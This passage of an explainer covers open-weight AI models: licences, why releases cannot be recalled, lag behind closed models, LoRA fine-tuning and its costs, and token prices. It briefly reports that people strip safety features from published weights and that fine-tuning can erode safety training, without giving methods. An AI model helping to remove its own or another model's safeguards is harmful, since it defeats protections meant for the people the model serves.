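# Open-weight AI models: benefits for small businesses, safety risks and the regulation of release

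## What publishing a model's weights means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, study it, and change it by training it further. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet.

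Publishing a model's weights creates both benefits and dangers because the developer loses control of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote guidelines for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, titled *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They say open weights let any organisation inspect, adapt and run a model as it chooses. They also warn that people can remove a published model's safety features and share the altered model outside the control of anyone accountable for it. The benefits to small businesses, the added danger and regulators' options all depend on what the developer releases and on what terms.

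### Weights, training and inference

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Software turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The basic step multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. For example, two inputs x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, give w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

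Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The developer's software feeds text to the model, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The weights store what the model has learned, including which instructions to refuse, so the file that contains them is valuable to anyone who obtains it.

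The files are large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). That is a little over half a byte per weight, because developers store the numbers at low precision to save memory. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, and its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes (KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights to process each token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth, but the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory.

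### How a business reaches a model

A business uses a closed model through the developer's app or its API, an interface that lets the firm's software send text to the developer's computers and get an answer back. Developers usually charge for API use per million tokens, with a higher price for the text the model produces than for the text it receives.

With an open-weight model, the firm can choose to download the weights and do the inference itself. This takes few commands. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists one that installs a free program, vLLM, and another that starts a server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. The firm's existing software may then need little more than a new address for its requests.

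The obstacle is hardware. KIberblick reports that Ergo needs at least four or eight of the newest data-centre graphics processors, depending on the type. Few small firms own even one. According to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, most users are also unlikely to run Kimi K3 themselves. Smaller open models need much less hardware but are less capable. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla compared the best scores available at each level of hardware on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of many tests. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The 23-point drop is large, given that the best open and closed models were three points apart at the time.

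Most small businesses that want a large open model will therefore go to a hosting company, which keeps a copy on its own hardware and sells access through an API. To the customer this feels much like using a closed model, except that several companies can sell the same one. Two days after Ergo's release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. Amazon charged $1 per million tokens in and $3 per million out, and the cheapest competitor charged a tenth less.

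The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, points out that a company running a model itself is responsible for security, monitoring and maintenance, and may have no provider to indemnify it if an output infringes a copyright or causes harm. A hosting company may offer such protection, but the customer then has to vet another supplier and send it data.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers a range of arrangements, and people often use "open source" for all of them.

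| Degree | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers from the model, usually for a fee | Claude, GPT |
| Gated download | The weights, once the developer has approved an application | Meta's first LLaMA, February 2023 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with limits on who may use them or for what | Kimi K3, Ergo |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, with almost no conditions | DeepSeek-R1, under the MIT licence |
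| Full release | The weights, the training code and the data | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

Some models fall between the rows of the table. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the chipmaker NVIDIA's Nemotron models as the main example, because NVIDIA publishes much of the training data but not all of it. Restrictions on who can download a model also vary. Many Hugging Face pages only require visitors to log in and accept the licence, which keeps almost nobody out, while Meta at first gave LLaMA to researchers whose applications it had accepted.

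The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has long decided which software licences count as open source, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require releasing the data itself, because the OSI reasoned that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared. Critics replied that nobody can fully study a model without seeing the data it was trained on.

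The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, also from 2024, sorts models into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science adds the training datasets, a research paper and snapshots of the weights saved during training. Developers must use open licences for all three classes.

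The Linux Foundation grades openness in classes, while the OSI's definition is pass or fail, although Tse and colleagues describe both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum. The same release can therefore qualify under one scheme and fail the other. If a developer publishes weights and documentation under the MIT licence and keeps its training code private, the model reaches the Linux Foundation's lowest class but fails the OSI's test. If the developer adds all its code and a thorough description of the data, the model passes the OSI's test but still falls short of the Linux Foundation's Open Science class, because the data themselves are not released. Kimi K3 and Ergo would fail both schemes on their licences alone.

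Few prominent models come close to meeting the stricter standards. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Some models are released in full, including OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Missing data and code matter more to someone who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does, or to check what went into it, than to a business that only wants to run or adapt it. For such a business, the licence is more important.

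### What current licences allow

The MIT licence, a short software licence, is the usual benchmark for permissive licences. It lets a business use a model commercially, change it, and share or sell copies, provided each copy includes the copyright notice. The model comes with no warranty.

Moonshot's licence terms became stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, as Willison shows by quoting both licences. The K2 licence, from July 2025, was the MIT text with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has its own licence, so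 a firm that has read the terms for one version still has to read them for the next.

Amazon's licence for Ergo uses the same threshold. According to KIberblick, it applies only to companies that offer the model to outsiders through an API, and it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, including sales unrelated to Ergo. Everyone else may use Ergo commercially, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task), redistribute it and sell the result. This includes a software firm that builds a support chat into its own product, whatever its revenue. Every copy of the model must come with a copy of the licence, but nobody has to credit Amazon.

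That firm must follow Amazon's list of acceptable uses. Amazon forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. It requires human oversight, testing and notices to the people who use the product when the model is used for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and a recruitment start-up that builds on Ergo anyway carries the risk alone.

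Size limits like these rarely apply to a small business directly, but they do affect its suppliers. Interconnected, a technology blog, called Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A small firm that cannot run K3 itself therefore depends largely on hosts that have an agreement with Moonshot. On the day of release, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, already listed seven providers for K3. Most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did, so publishing the weights had not yet led to much price competition. Licences of this kind are spreading, according to Florian Brand, who discussed Ergo with Lambert in *Podcast #21* (2026).

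Other licence terms can shut out even the smallest firms. The Chinese developer MiniMax lets people download its M2.7 model and use it freely for research or private experiments, but any commercial use needs the company's written permission, BestHub reports. This requirement applies to businesses of any size, and commercial use includes paid products and any deployment of a modified version. Cooley warns that some licences also ban using a model or its outputs to develop a competing one. Ergo's licence does not address this.

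### Borderline cases

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model in the ordinary sense, because that term depends on who can get the weights, and even a big hosting company can download them in minutes. But such a company may not earn money with the model until it has signed a contract, so K3 is not open source. The OSI's older definition for software has ten points, two of which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. A rule that applies only to large firms in one line of business conflicts with both. Milder clauses are harder to judge. Kimi K2's licence barred nobody and only required big companies to display a name. When Stef raised it on an OSI mailing list in July 2025, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, people on other forums were already arguing over whether it broke the definition.

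A model that a customer fine-tunes through an API is still closed, because the weights stay with the developer. According to Briefly's *Amazon Has New Frontier AI Models*, by December 2025 customers could fine-tune versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, and Amazon had launched Nova Forge, a service that let them mix their own data into unfinished versions of its Nova models. A customer can end up with a model that nobody else has, but still depends on the developer for access to it. If the developer raises its prices, changes its policy or goes out of business, a firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it, while a firm with a custom version behind an API may lose both the model and the work that went into it.

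A model becomes open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, not when it promises to. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 with a release date for the weights, but at first offered the model only on its own platform. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that demand overwhelmed the company's computers and that within three days it had stopped taking new subscriptions. K3 remained closed until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights and other companies could start hosting it.

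### Why release runs one way

Moonshot could publish the weights whenever it liked, but no developer can undo such a release. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of managing their risks.

A developer cannot shut off downloaded copies of a model, because each one is complete and runs without contacting the developer. The developer does not know who holds copies, and the holders can make more. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies that exist elsewhere. Changing the licence does not help much either. New terms can govern later versions, but the MIT licence, for example, has no clause that lets a developer withdraw it from people who already have the model.

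A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them, as Meta learned with the first LLaMA. Meta gave the model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. The copies kept spreading after Meta sent takedown notices, and Lambert's October 2026 timeline of open-weight models still links to the weights on a Hugging Face account that does not belong to Meta. Weights released deliberately to the public are certainly no easier to recall.

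The developer can still sue people who break the licence, if it can find them, but this may achieve little in practice. Amazon banned users from removing Ergo's safeguards, yet KIberblick reported the day after the release that modified versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face.

The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, or withdraw the model overnight. When a model has been downloaded, its holder must choose to install a correction. This protects businesses whose products depend on the model, since nobody can take it away or quietly alter it. But it also means that a developer that publishes too soon cannot undo the release, whereas one that waits too long can still publish later.

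### Who publishes the leading models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, and the other main developers are Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies, by Mozilla's count. OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so its figures probably overstate open models' share of the whole market.

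American developers again became major publishers of open-weight models in the second half of 2026. Ergo is the strongest of their models, and the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, along with NVIDIA and Meta, publish others. In Europe, France's Mistral also publishes model weights. A company that publishes one model's weights may still withhold those of the next. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API, according to BestHub.

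*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind.

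The lag behind closed models was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Earlier flagships started out 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024), 130 days behind (DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025) and 95 days behind (Kimi K3), so the lag has not narrowed steadily. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both calculations leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, so the lag behind the most advanced models is longer.

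The gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers, on purpose or by accident, train their models on material resembling the public tests. The figures Amazon (2026) published with Ergo fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own programming tasks, which the company keeps out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Ergo 65.4, while Fable 5.2 scored 78.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, another closed model, scored 85.3. Amazon has an interest in showing Ergo ahead of Kimi on its own test, but not in showing it about 20 points behind Opus.

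The gap is even wider on very long tasks, where the best open model scored 20.5 in Amazon's tests and the best closed one 72.6. The evidence conflicts for ordinary professional work. In Amazon's runs of GDPval, a test built from office tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, just under Opus 5.5 at 90.8 and above Fable 5.2 at 84.4. Mozilla used a different version of that test and slightly older models, and found that closed models led by 92 points on Elo, a chess-style rating, which amounts to winning about 63 of every 100 comparisons. Because the results are so uneven, a lag measured in months is a poor guide to performance on any particular job, and a firm will learn more by trying both kinds of model on its own work.

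## How fine-tuning adapts an open model to one task

An open model may nearly do the job a firm needs. For instance, it may sort customer emails sensibly, but not into the categories the firm's staff use. With a copy of the weights, the firm can fine-tune the model on examples of its own work. Customers of closed models have fewer ways to do this than they had in 2025, because many developers of closed models have since discontinued their fine-tuning products, according to an August 2026 article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

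### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Prompting and retrieval are two simpler ways than fine-tuning to improve a model's answers. Prompting means writing better instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples. In retrieval, software searches the firm's documents when a question arrives and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Both methods change only the input to a general model, while fine-tuning changes the behaviour the model has learned, according to a book chapter published by Manning.

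Retrieval suits facts, especially facts that change. A wholesaler that wants a chatbot to quote today's prices should keep the price list where software can look it up, because a model that learned the prices in training would keep quoting them after they changed. Fine-tuning suits judgements and formats that staff can demonstrate more easily than they can describe. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, an Airbnb engineering article from November 2026, compare prompting to a school exercise in which children write instructions for making a sandwich and the teacher misreads them on purpose. Even very detailed instructions leave room for some lapse of common sense. The wholesaler could also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model to write in the house style and using retrieval for the prices.

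### The procedure, step by step

A Mastercard project is a good running example because the team published its method in detail. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) wanted small models to read the cryptic lines on card statements and sort their contents into ten fields, such as merchant, street, city and phone number.

Fine-tuning begins with examples that pair an input with the output the firm wants. Mastercard's experts wrote the correct fields for 8,015 statement lines. A small firm may already have similar examples in its records, such as old support emails that staff sorted into categories, though somebody has to check them for mistakes.

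Before training, the firm sets some examples aside. The Mastercard team used 6,125 for training and kept 668 for validation and 1,222 for testing. The validation examples are meant for choosing between versions of the model, and the test examples for measuring the chosen version on examples not used to train or choose it. The team instead saved up to twelve versions during each training run and reported whichever did best on the test examples. The team acknowledges that this can make the results look better than they are.

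Training then works as it did when the developer first built the model, except that the model now learns to predict the firm's desired answer. Huang and colleagues trained on 16 examples per step, so one pass over the training set took 383 steps and all six passes took 2,298. The best versions mostly came between steps 1,400 and 2,000, and some later ones scored lower, so it is worth saving versions during training.

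Next the firm gives the tuned model and the unmodified one the same test, which sometimes shows an obvious difference. *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of the British research supercomputer Isambard, asks the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for three tips for staying healthy. The model gives three, then repeats the question and its answers over and over. After training on 3,200 examples of instructions and responses, it gives three tips and stops. The model already had the knowledge and the training only changed how it responded, which is why hundreds of examples are enough for some tasks, according to the tutorial.

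A firm should also test cheaper alternatives. To sort text into categories, Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, always starts with a decades-old method that counts the words in each document and learns which words go with which category. This method ignores word order, but it costs almost nothing to run and may be good enough for a task like spam filtering.

A tuned model's score can change when it is deployed, so the firm should repeat the test on the system that will serve the model. Huang and colleagues moved fourteen tuned models from a desktop workstation to a commercial hosting platform. Twelve scored within about one percentage point of their earlier results or slightly above them. The other two, both versions of a model called Aya, lost 2.7 and 5.1 points, and the team could not establish why.

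A firm has to repeat the training when its task changes, for example when it adds a category, or when it moves to a new base model. A training service can force such a move by retiring the old model. Thinking Machines' service dropped 19 base models on a single day in June 2026, according to its list of retired models. A firm with its own copy of the base model can train it elsewhere, but it will probably want a better one eventually, and will then have to train and test again.

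### How LoRA cuts the work

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, takes a lot of memory. Isambard gives a figure of about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the direction in which to adjust it, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that steady the adjustments. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes before it processes any text.

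Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA uses

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W' is the matrix the tuned model uses, and A and B are two much smaller matrices that hold everything learned during fine-tuning. The rank r sets their size. The person running the training chooses the scaling constant α, which sets the strength of the correction.

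Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of 4,096. With a rank r of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and condenses the incoming list to 16 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back to 4,096. The software multiplies this correction by α/r and adds it to W's output. Isambard uses this rank and an α of 32, which doubles the correction.

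The saving comes from A and B being much smaller than W. W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for any matrix as r × (inputs + outputs), so halving the rank r halves the number of values to train. Across all of Llama 3.1 8B, Isambard's settings train 42 million numbers out of 8.07 billion, or about 0.5%.

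This saving limits the corrections LoRA can make. Whatever the input, BA can only add some mixture of the 16 patterns in B's columns, whereas full fine-tuning can change W in any way. In practice, this limit seems to make little difference to performance. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, found that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on four models, including GPT-3. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA kept a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieved. Rank also made little difference at Mastercard, where a rank-8 version of the company's 8-billion-weight model came within 0.2 percentage points of the version already in production, which used rank 32 according to the company's records.

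The evidence for LoRA is less favourable when there is very little or very much training data. With only a handful of examples, LoRA may learn too slowly. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) found that full fine-tuning reached competitive accuracy on a word-labelling task with as few as 16 examples, while LoRA kept improving up to 256. With very large amounts of new text, LoRA's small matrices may lack the capacity to learn it all, though few small firms have that much text.

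The product BA has the same shape as W, so a firm can add the two together once and get a model that runs exactly as fast as the original. The firm can also keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter. Isambard's adapter is a few hundred megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the full model. A hosting company can load a customer's adapter on top of a base model it already runs for others, as O'Reilly points out, so the customer doesn't have to rent a whole machine and can take the file to another host. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) recommends training the adapter on a cloud service and then running it on private machines. The training examples still have to go to the cloud service.

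### Memory and prices

LoRA still has to hold the frozen weights in memory. A variant called QLoRA reduces the memory they need by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values, and converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation. The adapter stays at 16 bits. The table gives the memory needed to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. Isambard's figures cover the weights and the values that training tracks for them, while FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, part of a benchmark of LoRA on financial tasks, measured the total memory in use.

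| Method | Weights and training values (Isambard) | Measured total (FinLoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | about 119 GiB | not measured |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | about 16 GiB | 30.9 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | about 5 GiB | 8.3 GB |

The measured totals are higher because training also stores intermediate results for the text it is processing. Full fine-tuning of this model needs more than one data-centre processor with 96 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), whereas the 4-bit version fits on a good gaming card. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) cites a larger model, with 65 billion weights, that fits on a single 48 GB card with QLoRA.

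Firms without a suitable graphics card can pay a training service by the token. According to Together AI's *Pricing* page, the usual charge covers the tokens in the training set multiplied by the number of passes, plus the tokens used for validation, at a rate that depends on the model's size. Services normally pack several short examples together. Turning packing off can inflate the bill, because the customer then pays for every example as if it had the maximum length.

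Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* page lists the cost of training Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, as $0.44 per million tokens. A newer model of similar size, Qwen3.5-9B, costs $1.46, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, costs $32. A firm that makes three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 1.5 million tokens and pay 66 cents for Qwen3-8B. Training on 50 million tokens, which Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, equates to 10,000 to 15,000 examples over a few passes, would cost $22 on Qwen3-8B and $1,600 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Huynh estimates that someone with working training code could do the Qwen3-8B job with less than $5 of rented processor time, though his employer rents out processors.

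These prices cover one successful run, and a firm will usually need several. Mastercard's 23 runs took about 462 hours on a desktop workstation, an average of 20 hours each, and testing the saved versions took another 195 hours. Preparing the examples can cost more than the computing. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, 1,000 examples take 33 hours. Running the finished model is a separate expense. Together AI, for example, bills by the minute for a dedicated machine.

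### Tuned small models against large general ones

Airbnb's benchmark is among the most useful comparisons because it used a real task and recent closed models. The company screens what users write for breaches of its rules on pricing and payment. The model has to return a result within 200 milliseconds because the text cannot be published until it does.

Gibson and Elmalaha scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. When breaches are rare, F1 is more informative than the percentage of correct answers, because a model that never flagged anything would be right nearly every time but have an F1 of zero. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a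 recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of about 0.88.

Airbnb fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 2 billion effective parameters (weights), using hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples. On 10,000 weighted test examples, the model's F1 score rose from 0.563 to 0.902, matching the best closed models. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it was far cheaper to run at Airbnb's volume.

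The result needs some qualification, partly because Airbnb was testing the output of its own software. It also picked the cut-off score that gave each open model its best F1, while most closed models returned only a yes or no, which slightly favours the tuned model. Gibson and Elmalaha say that other measures ranked the models almost identically. More important, the closed models had a prompt of only about 400 words. With a 2,700-word prompt full of worked examples, they gained one to three points and roughly matched the tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore gave Airbnb little or no advantage in quality over the best closed models, but it achieved that quality with a model small enough to answer in time.

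Few small firms have hundreds of thousands of examples. Mastercard used 6,125, which is closer to what a small firm might collect, and fine-tuning on them greatly improved every model the team tried. The table shows the F1 scores of four of these models before and after tuning, using the shorter of the two prompts tested.

| Model | Weights | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.005 | 0.855 |
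| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 0.271 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion | 0.758 | 0.966 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.698 | 0.966 |

Model size mattered much less after training than before. The 4-billion-weight Qwen got all ten fields exactly right in 92% of records, up from 47% before training. Part of the gain came from learning the required format, which the untuned Qwen followed in 4% of its answers. A longer prompt that spelled out the format raised this to 68% but lowered the model's F1 to 0.654, so better instructions alone did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues did not test a large closed model, so their results don't show whether a firm would do as well by paying for one.

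*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) makes that comparison on relation extraction, which means working out from a text how two people or things are connected, such as who works for whom. Tuned models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights averaged 0.83 and 0.84 over seven sets of tests, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closed models received the list of possible relations but no worked examples, while the best tuned models received two. A tuned model given no examples still averaged 0.82, so the examples do not explain the gap. A closed model with a long prompt like Airbnb's might have narrowed it, and both closed models have since had successors.

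Fine-tuning can work with only a few hundred examples. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compared OpenAI's ready-made model for spotting personal data with XLM-RoBERTa, a small older model that the researchers fine-tuned. With 100 examples, the fine-tuned model scored higher in French, German and Spanish; in German its F1 was 0.83, against 0.60 for OpenAI's model. It needed about 500 examples to score higher on artificial English data and at least 1,000 on medical and legal text. These figures are for marking text as personal or not. When the fine-tuned model had to distinguish 17 kinds of personal data, 100 examples provided only about six of each kind, and its F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.89 on the simpler task.

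Gains are smaller when a model has to carry out several steps. *String* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for AI agents, tuned four open models on records of successful work and tested them on 20 new tasks. After tuning, the number of tasks solved rose from 12 to 14 for one model, from 13 to 16 for another and from 16 to 18 for a third, and stayed at 17 for the fourth. With so few tasks, differences of this size could easily be chance. A more convincing result is that all four generated 50% to 80% fewer tokens per task, because they no longer had to work out by trial and error how the system's commands worked.

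### Where fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning suits stable tasks. For tasks that change from week to week or come up rarely, Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large general model with a good prompt. Someone can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while updating a tuned model requires new examples, another training run and another round of tests. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told O'Reilly's author that a young company may not yet know what its task is, and that experiments with the most capable model available can help it find out. Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and builds AI products, wrote in the newsletter issue *Compact Vision-Language with Open Weights, Faster Learning, Diffusion in Few Steps* that the vast majority of his teams' applications do not use fine-tuning, although a small minority depend on it.

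Training on one task does not give a small model the broad reasoning of a large one. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), which used an 8-billion-weight model to edit simulations of electricity networks, treats a model of that size as too small for complex comprehension and reasoning. It tuned the model on 1,680 examples for one narrow part of the job and used a general model to coordinate the whole. Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, accuracy on an unrelated reference task fell below 20% after LoRA training with 512 examples. A business that wants one model to sort invoices and answer staff questions should retest it on the questions after training it on the invoices. A model may lose some of its safety training in the same way.

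A firm with little data does not know in advance how many examples it needs. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that some tasks need a few dozen examples to reach human-level performance and others need thousands. It proposes a way to estimate the number from a few labelled examples without training the model. A firm can also train on half of its examples and then on all of them. If the score is higher with the full set, more examples will probably help. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable. Two runs on the same data can give quite different models, so results from very small sets may be unreliable.

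Fine-tuning needs good data as well as enough of it. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that tuning models on 5,000 worked solutions to research-level mathematics problems, written by another AI model and then filtered, raised their scores by an average of 9.2 points. In an early run, a model trained on unfiltered answers scored close to zero on nearly every test. A small firm would make the same kind of mistake if it trained a model on every old support reply, including the wrong ones. The best examples may also have to come from experienced employees, and the law firm CMS asks in *Small but mighty* (2026) whether they will willingly help to train a tool that could replace them.

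A tuned model can lose its advantage when a better general model comes out. CMS, drawing on a Financial Times article, says this has often happened to models specialised for whole professions such as medicine or law. It thinks models tuned on a single firm's knowledge may keep their advantage longer, because general models have no access to that knowledge. It cites a hedge fund that trained a model on its investment staff's working methods and reportedly made almost 30% fewer errors with it than with frontier models.

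The argument is plausible for knowledge that staff cannot easily write down, but weaker for anything that fits in a prompt. Airbnb's rules were also its own, yet closed models roughly caught up once they were given 2,700 words of explanation. An advantage in speed should last longer because large models remain slow, but new rivals include Jev, a general-purpose classifier released in September 2026. Jev was the most accurate untuned model in Airbnb's tests that could answer in under 100 milliseconds. Raschka still expects a model trained for one narrow, well-defined problem to compete with Jev on accuracy, speed and cost. A firm that has kept its test examples can compare its model with each new one in an afternoon.

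## When an open model saves a small business money

Airbnb's fine-tuned model cost about a hundredth as much to run as the closed models it matched, but Airbnb sends it thousands of requests a minute. A small business may send a few hundred a day. At that scale, the argument that an open model saves money has four premises:

1. An open model costs less to run than a closed one.
2. It does the firm's work well enough.
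3. A small firm has the means to use it.
4. The saving exceeds the cost of setting the model up and looking after it.

If any of these conditions fails, the firm saves nothing. Most research covers prices and test scores. The cost of setting up a model varies from firm to firm, so a worked example is more useful than a market average for estimating it.

### The price of a token

Open models are cheap mainly because many companies can sell the same one. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Sixteen companies sold access to the open model DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets sold Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Among open models, those hosted by more companies tended to be cheaper, although the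 correlation was weak.

Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, weighted by usage. Their average prices for the summer were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio closer to eight. They compared only input-token prices, because input makes up most of the traffic.

The gap was still there a year later. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, estimated that the typical closed price was 5.6 times the typical open one in November 2026, with a margin of error from 3.75 to 9.05. It found no clear sign that the gap had widened or narrowed since 2023.

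These ratios compare groups of models that differ in size and ability, so a firm can't use them to work out what it would save on a particular job. The price gap is much smaller among the most capable models. In September 2026 Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. Prices also vary widely among open models. Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, according to *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) by Vercel, which runs a gateway between companies' products and AI models.

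Closed developers sell cheap models too. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) lists cheaper Chinese open-weight models among the pressures on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models are worth the money. If that pressure contributed to the cut, open models save money even for businesses that never use them. Nagle and Yue consider such an effect likely, but they cannot confirm it with their data.

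Prices of open models also change more often. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded list prices daily for 90 days to mid-November and counted 732 changes, 97% of them for open-weight models. The median change was 21%. A firm that needs predictable costs may dislike this, although four in ten changes only returned a model to an earlier price.

### The estimate of $24.8 billion in forgone savings

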